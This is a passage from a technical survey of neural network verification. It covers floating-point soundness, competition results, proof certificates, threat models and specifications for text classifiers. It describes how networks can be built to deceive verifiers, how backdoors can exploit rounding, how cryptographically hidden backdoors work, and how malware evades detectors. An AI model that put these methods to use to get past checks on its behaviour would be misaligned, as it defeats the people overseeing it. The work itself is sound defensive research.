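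The third step works because tiny changes to the input cause erratic changes in the rounding error. Jia and Rinard saw the scores fluctuate in this way even when every ReLU stayed in the same state.

They tried 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. They found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the other four, accounted for 32 of the 82.

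Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each reference image so that the proof would barely succeed. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to be that close to the limit, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are false. But an attacker who can choose the reference image could set its brightness in the same way.

A less precise verifier was harder to exploit. CROWN, the linear relaxation method on which α,β-CROWN builds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose enough that a proof succeeds only when there is some margin.

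### Networks built to deceive a verifier

That protection disappears if the attacker supplies the network. Jia and Rinard consider this realistic, because someone might accept an untrusted network if a verifier has proven it robust. To deceive CROWN, they built a network in which one class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷. The other class's score is exactly 0 throughout the perturbation set, but by so small a margin that rounding errors can push it above 10⁻⁷. CROWN reported the network as robust, and Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for all five implementations. Multiplying the scores by 10⁷ and limiting them to between −2 and 2 would make them look ordinary.

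In 2021, Zombori and colleagues deceived complete verifiers with a network that, as Szász and colleagues describe it, was designed to cause numerical errors in the verifiers' mixed integer solver. Zombori and colleagues also developed a way to insert such a mechanism into any existing network as a backdoor, a hidden part that changes the network's answers when triggered. When Szász and colleagues later ran several verifiers on this network, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly missed the backdoor, while DeepPoly, DeepZ and the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN detected it. They report that only verifiers that use some form of optimisation are vulnerable to this attack.

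Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network as a function of real numbers, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed program. Their own backdoors exploit the difference between the two, so the attack works even if the verifier makes no numerical error.

Suppose someone replaces the bias 1 in the example network's score y0 with the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In exact or 64-bit arithmetic the sum is 1, so the property still holds at ε = 0.4. In 32-bit arithmetic the sum is 0, so y0 is 0 and every input with a positive y1, which is three quarters of the square, gets class 1.

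Szász and colleagues put backdoors of this kind into an MNIST network, whose accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when the trigger was active. Two of the backdoors respond to precision, one to 32-bit and one to 64-bit arithmetic, and three respond to the order of addition. The hardest one to detect adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. In this order the result is 512, but if 2⁵³ comes first, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0.

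They tested the order backdoors in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They also ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images:

| Backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
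| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The network with the easiest order backdoor, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time. A developer who tested it only in batches of ten would have seen nothing wrong.

The precision backdoors are the strongest evidence against the verifiers, because all ten configurations missed a backdoor that actually reverses the network's behaviour. None of the eight environments triggered the hardest order backdoor, so missing it matters only if some other environment would trigger it. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover every possible order, because working out which orders a complex environment can produce is very hard. They attribute the four successes with the harder order backdoor to luck, since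 they had proved that the methods involved offer no guarantee.

### Accounting for rounding

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting interval is slightly too wide, but it is certain to contain the exact value. DeepZ, DeepPoly and PyRAT are, according to their developers, sound under floating-point arithmetic. MIPVerify instead relies on Gurobi, whose 64-bit arithmetic is not exact.

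Outward rounding covers the deployed program's errors only if the verifier uses the same precision and adds in the same order as the program. Szász and colleagues proved that for any fixed way of rounding, there are sums where an interval calculated in one order misses a result that another order gives. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always give the lowest result. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, because others have proved that a very similar problem is.

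Verifying the network for one fixed execution environment is more practical. If the program always adds in the same order, a verifier that follows that order and applies the same rounding rules can give a sound bound, but the proof then applies only to that program. Jia and Rinard note that switching to the Winograd algorithm, or to hardware with lower precision, would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis. They recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Declaring a floating-point type in VNN-LIB 2.0 does not fully specify the implementation, because ONNX does not specify the order of addition.

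Jia and Rinard discuss three other remedies, and describe their costs in words rather than running times:

- **Exact solvers** that calculate with fractions would remove the verifier's errors, but are probably too slow. The network would also have to run in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of offered.
- **Conservative solvers** that round in the safe direction are more feasible. Every other calculation in the verifier has to be conservative too.
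- **Quantisation** restricts the network to a coarse grid of numbers. If activations are multiples of s0, weights are multiples of s1, and s0·s1 is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the grid removes the error completely.

The example network has whole-number weights, so if its inputs are multiples of 0.01, its exact scores are too. Rounding the computed score to two decimal places then removes an error of 2·10⁻⁷. The drawback is that the network has to be quantised, meaning that its values are restricted to a fixed grid. Jia and Rinard considered the training and verification of quantised networks much less explored than that of ordinary ones.

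Jia and Rinard reject the practice of proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because a network can magnify rounding errors by any factor. No fixed safety buffer is therefore large enough for every untrusted network. For a particular network, however, an engineer can calculate an upper bound on the rounding error and require a larger margin, as with the example at ε = 0.4.

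### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. Jia and Rinard cite reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify sometimes gave wrong results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify produced invalid numbers for networks with some connections removed.

Most benchmarks are bad at revealing such errors because nobody knows the correct answers. If a verifier reports a false property as proven and no other program finds a counterexample, the mistake goes unnoticed. This is more likely with the competition's vision transformer benchmark, which excludes most images with known adversarial examples. The CIFAR-100 benchmark includes such images, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound verifiers.

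SAT ReLU avoids the problem because the answers to its logical formulas are known in advance. Satisfiable formulas can therefore expose false proofs, and unsatisfiable ones can expose false claims of a violation. Only α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved every instance in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues report that the sampling tool SobolBox gave ten correct answers and 33 that counted as incorrect.

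SoundnessBench tests only for false proofs. Every instance contains a planted counterexample that PGD and similar attacks rarely find, so a program that assumes a property is true because its attack failed will give wrong answers. SoundnessBench treats any reported proof as a likely sign of a bug.

Three verifiers received points on the 50 instances in 2025. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in every one, though this is less impressive because its own team proposed the benchmark. NeuralSAT found 30 but wrongly reported 12 other properties as proven, and CORA found none and wrongly reported 18 as proven. It is unclear from the results whether the false proofs came from programming errors, rounding or the settings the teams chose.

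### Counterexamples that failed to replay

To settle disagreements, the competition requires a verifier that reports a violation to supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. This rule first caused problems in 2025, when some counterexamples violated the property on the verifier's machine but not on the organisers'. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to rounding differences between the machines.

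They published two sets of results. The official ranking used zero tolerance, which means that a counterexample has to violate the property when the organisers run it. The alternative also accepts inputs that miss a violation by at most 10⁻⁶. The number of incorrect results changed considerably:

| Verifier | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Where the increase came from |
|---|---|---|---|
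| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | |

SobolBox's increase comes entirely from sentence classifiers. On safeNLP it gave 1,031 answers, of which 21 counted as incorrect with zero tolerance and 403 with the small tolerance. These errors come more from the limits of sampling than from a bug, and SobolBox's developer calls its "unsatisfiable" answers unsound.

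The zero-tolerance results contain contradictions. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, NNV received points for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. These total 219, so on at least 19 instances both verifiers received points for opposite answers. NNV came first on this benchmark, but with the small tolerance, 19 of its proofs counted as incorrect, its benchmark score fell from 100 to 0, and nnenum overtook it in the overall ranking. Many of NNV's CIFAR-100 proofs may have come from its probabilistic conformal method.

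SoundnessBench shows the same problem. With zero tolerance, CORA earned 180 points for claimed proofs of 18 properties that the designers had made false. Scoring with a tolerance is more accurate here, but it can penalise a correct proof. At ε = 0.4999999, the example network's smallest margin is 2·10⁻⁷, so the property is true. But the input (0.4999999, 0) misses a violation by less than 10⁻⁶, so it would count as a counterexample under tolerant scoring, and a verifier that had proved the property would lose 150 points.

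The counts also include cases where a verifier claimed a violation but supplied no valid counterexample, so not every incorrect result is a false proof. A count of 0 doesn't show that a verifier is sound, because a false proof is detected only if another program finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found the most counterexamples, so it was the most likely to expose false proofs by the other verifiers, which were less able to expose its own. nnenum was not scored on SoundnessBench.

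For future competitions, Kaulen and colleagues suggest using the known answers where they exist and searching for counterexamples that work on different hardware. But a counterexample that works only on the hardware where a network is deployed is still a real failure for whoever deploys it.

### Proof certificates

A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check than a counterexample, because the user has to trust the verifier's code and any solver it calls. A proof certificate is a record of the proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

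For the example network at ε = 0.4, a certificate could list the three cases from the proof by splitting. A counterexample would need h1 + h2 > 1. For each case, the certificate gives the numbers by which to multiply certain known inequalities so that they add up to a contradiction:

| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so h1 = 0 | h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.4, plus ½ times x1 ≤ 0.4, plus ½ times −x2 ≤ 0.4 | h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8 |
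| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, so h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = 0 | x1 ≤ 0.4, plus x2 ≤ 0.4 | h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, so h1 + h2 = 2·x1 | 2 times x1 ≤ 0.4 | h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover the whole square, that each inequality follows from the network, the query or the case, and that the sums are correct. The verifier spends its time finding the cases and the multipliers, which the checker doesn't have to do. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker can also avoid rounding errors by calculating with exact fractions, such as 2/5 for 0.4.

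A certificate of this form needs an entry for every case. If branch and bound examines a million cases, the verifier has to save information about each one that it would otherwise discard, and the checker has to go through them all. Activation functions other than ReLU, such as the sigmoid, also need bounds that the checker can confirm.

Certificates would catch a false proof caused by a bug or by numerical errors in a solver, as in the attack by Zombori and colleagues. That would be particularly useful for AI-written verifiers like vibecheck. But a certificate over the real numbers doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program. The altered example network, with 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as its bias, would receive a valid certificate at ε = 0.4 and still fail in 32-bit arithmetic.

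Checking a certificate also requires an exact definition of what the query and the network file mean. Roy and colleagues write that the lack of a formal semantics in VNN-LIB 1.0 hindered the development of certificates. Version 2.0 provides a formal semantics for the query, but not for the ONNX file.

In 2022, Isac, Barrett and colleagues published a method for producing proofs. In 2025, Elboher and colleagues published a paper on proofs that use abstraction, and Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer published one on generating and checking proofs. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT. The 2025 competition did not require certificates, but Kaulen and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

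## Which attacks a robustness proof covers

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Suppose a verifier has proved that the example network returns class 0 for every input within 0.4 of (0, 0). The proof holds whatever the attacker knows, even if they have the weights, unlimited computing time and a better search method than anyone has published. It also holds whatever the attacker wants the network to return, because the property allows no wrong class. But it only covers attackers who start from (0, 0), change each number by at most 0.4, and leave the network and the software around it alone.

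### Inputs that nobody has verified

The reference inputs in published results usually come from a test set. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images at ε = 2/255. If new images come from the same source, the verifier should succeed on about 66% of them, give or take 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Although each of the 6,604 results behind it is a proof, this figure is a statistical estimate, and a user can't tell from it whether the verifier will succeed on a particular new image.

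An attacker can also choose which kind of input to alter. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) verified small networks that sort malware into 25 families. The networks work on greyscale pictures of the program files, with each byte's value shown as brightness. On the simplest network, at ε = 2/255, the verifier NNV proved robustness for 104 of 125 pictures, five from each family. It succeeded on all five pictures in 17 families, but on none in Autorun.K and Swizzor.gen!I. It also proved none from these two families on the two larger networks. Five pictures are too few to estimate how often proofs succeed for a family, but an attacker who knew these results would start with one of those two families, whatever the average across all 25.

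A system could instead run the verifier on each input as it arrives, though someone may already have altered that input. If the network assigns the same class to every point within ε of the received input, and the attacker moved the original by at most ε, then the network assigns that class to the original too. With ε = 0.2, a system using the example network could accept (0.2, 0.1), because the class stays the same within a distance of 0.3. It would have to refuse (0.4, 0), where that distance is only 0.1.

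The check can take a long time and still end without a result, as it did for some images with the CIFAR-10 network above. Leino and colleagues' networks compute their guarantee along with the answer, which is much faster, but they also reject some inputs.

The system therefore needs a fallback. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) suggests withholding predictions made with low confidence, and a system could also withhold predictions it can't prove robust. Papernot warns that attackers can adapt to a confidence threshold, although this takes them more effort. They can't alter a prediction proven robust with changes smaller than ε, but they can deliberately send inputs that the system will refuse. A spam filter can pass such messages to a person, but a car's braking system has no time for that, so its fallback has to be safe too.

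### Rotations, patches and physical objects

Many known attacks use changes outside the usual perturbation sets. Engstrom and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, fooled image classifiers by rotating and shifting pictures. Rotating a picture slightly or shifting it by one pixel can produce a maximum-norm distance close to 1. Training against small pixel changes gave little protection against these attacks.

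*Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) describes a printed sticker that made a classifier mistake a banana for a toaster when placed beside the banana. A patch covers a small part of the picture but can change the pixels there completely, so a proof at ε = 8/255 does not cover such an attack.

Physical attacks also have to work from different angles and in different light. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on face recognition that uses printed eyeglass frames. The attackers chose smooth colour transitions so that the frames would look like ordinary glasses. The attack tolerated rotation, but certain lighting or camera distances could defeat it.

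Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that small-norm perturbations rarely match what real attackers do. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A spammer can write a new message and keep trying until one gets through. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real security problem in which the attacker has to keep the change imperceptible, and found no convincing example.

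*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) offers a possible example of an attacker who must keep changes small. A spam detector checks whether an email that shows a bank's logo really comes from the bank. The attacker wants to alter the logo enough that the detector misses it, but not so much that the recipient doubts it is genuine. Even here, a single ε describes the limit only roughly, because the limit depends on what a recipient would notice.

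Researchers who work on norm-bounded robustness can reply that it is a necessary first test. If a network fails when every pixel changes by 1/255, an attacker with more freedom can use that failure too. This is a good argument for images, because an attacker who sends an image file can set each pixel separately. It doesn't carry over to every domain, because a failed test isn't evidence of an exploitable weakness if no real object corresponds to the altered numbers.

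Goodfellow and Papernot called the usual neighbourhoods "somewhat arbitrary and conservative" and expected the true region of constant class to be larger and less regular. Verifiers can handle some other shapes. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, involves an indoor robot whose camera moves or turns slightly. It gives the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. The verifier has to account for every combination of these values, including images that no camera position would produce.

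This can make a true property look false. Suppose a camera movement t between 0 and 0.3 changes the input of the example network to (0.1 + t, 0.7 − t). The score y1 stays at 0.8, so the class is always 0. But the smallest box around these inputs also contains (0.4, 0.7), where y1 is 1.1 and the network returns class 1. Adding a layer that computes both inputs from t, and letting only t vary, would make the query more precise.

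The camera movements in MetaRoom are also tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A proof that covers them shows that the method works, but a robot's camera will move much further.

Another benchmark uses this more precise approach for slanted digits. A generator network creates the slanted image from the original and a few numbers that describe the distortion. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network and lets those numbers vary. The perturbation set then contains large but realistic pixel changes, as long as the generator is accurate. The proof doesn't cover real slanted digits that differ from the generated ones.

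### A malware classifier

Malware is the clearest example of how a perturbation set can differ from the changes an attacker can make. The attacker's program has to keep working, but nobody checks whether its code still resembles the original. Gimenez and colleagues conclude that the size of the change hardly matters.

A detector usually converts the program into a list of features, such as the number of imported functions, and the network receives only this list. A verifier can easily prove a property of all nearby lists, but the attacker edits the program rather than the list.

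Robinette and colleagues applied the verifiers NNV and nnenum to networks that distinguish malware from harmless programs using 2,381 features. They set ε for each feature as a percentage of its range. At 0.1%, NNV certified 19% of 100 samples on the smallest network when all features could vary, and 96% when only continuous and discrete features could vary.

By their count of feature types, these two groups contain only 39 of the 2,381 features. So the same network looks much more robust mainly because the property allows far fewer changes. Robinette and colleagues point out that many of the perturbations, such as changing a yes-or-no feature by 0.1%, mean nothing for a real program.

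The same problem can affect counts. In their example of a feature that ranges from 3 to 567, an ε of 0.1% allows a change of about 0.56. If the feature counts imported functions, adding or removing even one takes the program outside the perturbation set.

Two small detectors show that the mismatch occurs in both directions. Let class 1 mean "malicious", and let the two inputs be scaled counts, which can't be negative. Suppose the attacker can only add material to a program, so both inputs can only rise.

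- **Not robust for a small ε, but safe from this attacker.** The example network gives (0.6, 0) a y1 of 1.2 and detects the malware. With ε = 0.11 it is not locally robust, because (0.49, 0) would count as harmless. But y1 never falls when either count rises, so the attacker can't escape detection, however much they add.
- **Robust for a larger ε, but not safe.** Another detector keeps y0 = 1 and uses y1 = ReLU(x1 − 0.1·x2). At (2, 0), y1 is 2. With ε = 0.5 it can't fall below 1.45, so local robustness holds. An attacker who raises x2 to 11 lowers it to 0.9 and gets past the detector.

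Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish four constraints on real attacks. A program must be able to make the edits automatically, and the edited object has to keep its function, look plausible to a person, and survive preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. Edits also have side effects on other features. For example, an attacker who adds a harmless-looking function call may also have to add its parameters and the libraries it depends on.

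They prove two theorems about how feature changes relate to real edits. An attack on the program can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the classifier. So if a verifier proves that no permitted change does, no edit can succeed either. This holds only if the permitted changes include everything real edits can cause, including side effects. The converse needs the stronger condition that the attacker can produce a working program with any permitted feature list. Without it, a verifier's counterexample may not correspond to any program.

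Pierazzi and colleagues also built an attack on DREBIN, an Android malware detector. DREBIN is a linear classifier rather than a neural network, but it depends on features in the same way. The attack copies code from harmless apps into a malicious one and puts it behind conditions that are always false, so the copied code never runs. It disguises these conditions so that automatic analysis can't easily tell they are always false. The detector then finds features typical of harmless apps, while the malware works as before.

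Researchers attacked 5,330 malicious apps that the malware detector DREBIN had detected, and 4,108 that a hardened version had detected. Some attempts failed because of errors in the software that edits the apps. In all other cases the edited app evaded the detector, typically after a few minutes of computing.

Each DREBIN feature is 0 or 1, recording only whether something is present. In the maximum norm, a ball around an app with radius ε below 1 contains no altered app, while a ball with ε = 1 contains every possible combination of features. No choice of ε describes an attacker who can add features but not remove them. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) similarly argues that attacks on actual programs represent the real threat more accurately than attacks on features, and uses attacks on programs to harden a detector.

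Gimenez and colleagues define robustness in terms of what the attacker can do. They write P ⪯ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into program P′ using the available edits. A detector is robust if, whenever it detects P, it also detects every such P′, regardless of the number or size of the edits.

They then prove that a detector is robust if the attacker can only increase each feature and the score for "malicious" is monotone in every feature. The example network meets the second condition for non-negative inputs, but many common features fail the first. For example, an attacker may be unable to remove text from a program but can still lower a character's proportion by adding text that doesn't contain it.

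Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, and compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand. They ran eight attacks on 200 detected programs, with 60 seconds per attack. The detection score in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious program above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

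| Detector | Features | Detection score | Programs that no attack disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone neural network | 40 selected | 69.0% | 100% |
| Monotone decision trees | 40 selected | 76.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary neural network | 40 selected | 89.9% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 selected | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary decision trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |

Only the two monotone detectors have a proof, and they are much worse at recognising malware. The ordinary neural network also resisted every attack, but resisting 200 times shows only that its failure rate is below about 1.5% for these eight attacks with this time limit. The proof applies only to attackers without the source code. An attacker who has it can remove imported functions, which lowers features that the proof assumes can only rise.

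An attacker can also replace one function call with an equivalent one, which lowers one count and raises another. The sum of the two counts stays the same, so a detector can use it as a feature. ERDALT, another detector by Gimenez and colleagues, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. With the EMBER features, it reached a detection score of 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of programs. Gimenez and colleagues don't call it certified, because it can only learn about edits that appear in its examples.

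*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to groups of features and calculates a robustness radius for each program. It also reports better resistance to programs that rewrite their own code. But the proof covers only feature noise within the radius, and the paper leaves more complex real-world malware to future work.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A robustness certificate for an input doesn't guarantee that the classifier labels it correctly. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents the Shadow Attack, which looks for images that a certified classifier mislabels but still certifies with a large radius. Its changes to the images are large in norm, but people hardly notice them.

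The example network shows how this is possible. At (0, 0) it returns class 0, and the class stays the same up to a distance of 0.5. Suppose an attacker moves the input to (2, 0) and the correct class is still 0. The network now returns class 1, as it does for every input less than 1.5 away, so the wrong answer gets a larger certified radius than the correct one. Both certificates are valid, but neither covers a change as large as the attacker's, which was 2.

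The paper notes that its attack does not invalidate the certificates. But a large certified radius is not a sign that the model's answer is correct. A system that checks inputs as they arrive has to assume a limit on how much an attacker may already have changed them, and the certificate can't confirm that assumption.

Certificates can help an attacker. If a certificate rules out adversarial examples within 0.5 of an input, an attacker can skip that region and start the search at its edge. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) used certificates to find adversarial examples whose median size was more than 10% smaller than that of similar attacks. Keeping certificates secret would only slow the attacker down, because anyone who has the network can calculate them.

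### Hidden backdoors

Local robustness rules out some backdoors even if nobody knows the trigger, which is the input change that activates the backdoor. If a trigger changes the class and fits inside the perturbation set, the altered input is a counterexample to local robustness, so no correct proof can exist.

Robustness proofs can miss a trigger that changes the input by more than ε. Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(−x1 − 3), to the example network and gives it a weight of 10 in the score y1. When x1 is at least −3, h3 is 0 and the network behaves as before, so all proofs around (0, 0) up to ε = 0.5 remain valid. At (−4, 0), h3 is 1 and y1 rises from 0 to 10, which changes the class from 0 to 1. A verifier would detect this change only if someone ran it on the region around that point.

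In images, a trigger is often a small fixed pattern. Meng and colleagues note that it is difficult to verify a network against such triggers without knowing their pattern, location and size. A proof that one pattern has no effect does not rule out an effect from another pattern of similar size.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that a dishonest training service can hide a backdoor in a network. One of their constructions hides a check for a digital signature in the network. The owner of the secret key can slightly change any input so that it contains a valid signature, and the network then returns the answer the owner wants. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only run the network cannot feasibly find an input that reveals the backdoor. For certain training methods, they also construct backdoors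 that even someone who can inspect the weights and the training data cannot detect.

A network with such a backdoor has adversarial examples near practically every input, but attacks without the key fail to find them, so its robust accuracy could look excellent. If the trigger fits within ε, a sound verifier can't prove local robustness, because the property is false. But the verifier would have to forge a signature to report a counterexample. In practice it would probably run out of time, as it also does on many networks without a backdoor, so a timeout doesn't reveal one. A completed proof rules out every trigger within ε of the reference input, except that the backdoors of Szász and colleagues can survive it if they exploit rounding.

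### Attacks on the rest of the system

Robustness properties concern a finished network and its inputs. Some attacks begin earlier or target something else:

- **Poisoning.** An attacker manipulates the training data. The network may then learn the wrong class for certain inputs, and can be perfectly robust in giving it. Papernot suggests a safeguard for systems that keep learning after deployment: test each update on separate data and discard it if performance changes too much. This forces an attacker to make changes gradually.
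- **Model theft.** A robustness proof doesn't prevent an attacker from training a copy of the network on its answers. The proof does remain valid after the theft, since it never relied on secrecy.
- **The host system.** A network is only as secure as the computer it runs on. Papernot mentions side channels, which can leak the data a processor is working on. An intruder who can replace the network's answers doesn't need an adversarial example.

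Developers can also invalidate a proof by changing the system after verification. At ε = 0.48, the example network returns class 0 throughout the square. If an engineer later rounds its inputs to the nearest multiple of 0.3 to save memory, the input (0.46, 0) becomes (0.6, 0), and the network returns class 1. Quantising the weights also creates a new network that needs its own proof.

Preprocessing causes a similar problem. Many image classifiers first reduce a picture to a fixed size, and the verifier usually checks only the smaller version. Pierazzi and colleagues mention scaling attacks, which exploit this step with a picture that looks ordinary at full size but shows something else when reduced. The smaller picture may be far from every reference input, so a proof about small changes to those inputs doesn't cover it.

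### What standards and laws ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and an organisation must still choose the property and perturbation set that suit its application.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no value of ε and doesn't require a formal proof. A developer could submit a robustness proof as part of the evidence on adversarial examples, but would need other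 evidence for poisoning and confidentiality.

These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

European standards are supposed to turn Article 15 into more specific technical requirements. The drafts include prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. Once the EU has officially listed such a standard, a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Developers may still show compliance in another way.

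In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for "learning assurance", the process of showing that a trained model is fit for its purpose. The report explores formal methods as a source of evidence that a regulator might accept, but doesn't make them compulsory.

Collins Aerospace also contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP, which Kaulen and colleagues describe. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings, so that an airline can replace the part in time. Some properties let between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%, or to stay within an expected range under given conditions. An engineer can compare these percentages with a sensor's known accuracy, which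 gives the perturbation set a physical justification that an ε for pixels usually lacks.

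## Specifications for language models

The perturbation set of an image contains every version in which each pixel changes by at most ε. Text has no obvious counterpart, because nothing lies halfway between one word and another. The numeric codes that computers use for letters don't provide one either. The code for "b" is 98 and the code for "c" is 99, so the smallest possible change turns "bat" into "cat", since 98.5 stands for no letter.

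The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, mention the medical query "pain when straightening knee"; adding "no" reverses its meaning. Conversely, "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" share only the word "a", but a chatbot should answer both by disclosing that it is a machine.

A designer can list the permitted changes to a sentence, such as a few synonyms for each word. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five synonyms, the perturbation set contains 6¹⁰ sentences, or about 60 million. This set is finite and exactly defined, and interval arithmetic can bound the model's outputs over all of it without evaluating the sentences one by one. But someone has to check that the listed changes preserve the correct label, because replacing "good" with "best", for example, can change whether one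 sentence follows from another.

The output is harder to specify. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often with some randomness. A safety requirement could take the form

for every prompt x in X: f(x) ∉ H

where H is the set of harmful answers, but nobody has an agreed formula for H. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone else. A second network could decide which answers belong to H, much as Xie and colleagues used a network to define stop signs. A proof would then establish only that this second network never objects. Most existing proofs about text therefore concern a simpler question, which is whether a classifier gives a sentence the right label.

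### A box around paraphrases

Such a classifier can serve as a filter in front of a chatbot. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues built one filter that recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and another that recognises medical questions. Their method has four steps:

1. A program makes variants of a sentence. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", it might repeat a word, delete one or change the tense.
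2. An encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns the sentence and its variants into vectors. The classifier receives 30 numbers per sentence.
3. For each of the 30 numbers, the program records the lowest and highest value among these vectors. The 30 ranges define a box.
4. A verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same, correct class to every point in the box.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 units, like the safeNLP networks that Kaulen and colleagues describe, so verifiers can handle it easily.

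The example network illustrates the third and fourth steps if its two inputs stand for a sentence vector. Suppose a sentence has the vector (0, 0) and two paraphrases have the vectors (0.45, 0) and (0, 0.6). The score y1 is 0, 0.9 and 0.6 for these vectors, so all three sentences get class 0. The box around them also contains (0.45, 0.6), where y1 is 1.05 and the network returns class 1, so the proof fails even though this point may not correspond to any sentence.

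A box at an angle to the axes, with one side along the line between the two paraphrases, has the same area, 0.27, but y1 never exceeds 0.9 inside it, so the property holds there. Casadio and colleagues also rotate their boxes to align them with the directions in which the sentence vectors vary most. The tightest convex shape around the vectors would be better still, but computing it in 30 dimensions takes too long. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, but a sentence and six variants give only seven vectors.

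### The embedding gap

The encoder assigns a vector to every sentence, but most vectors do not correspond to any sentence. Researchers call this mismatch the embedding gap. Many also use the term when an encoder places sentences with different meanings close together. The gap creates three problems for a proof.

A box can contain points that correspond to no sentence, as in the example. These extra points make true properties harder to prove, but don't make a completed proof unsound.

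A new paraphrase can also fall outside the box. In the example, a sentence at (−0.1, −0.2) is outside both the original box and the rotated one. The network gives it the right class, but neither proof covers it. Casadio and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating new variants of the training sentences and counting how many fell inside at least one box. The table gives their results for a classifier with ordinary training and the verifier ERAN:

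| Boxes | Robot questions: boxes proven | Robot questions: new variants inside | Medical questions: boxes proven | Medical questions: new variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| ε = 0.05 around each sentence | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Around each sentence and its variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

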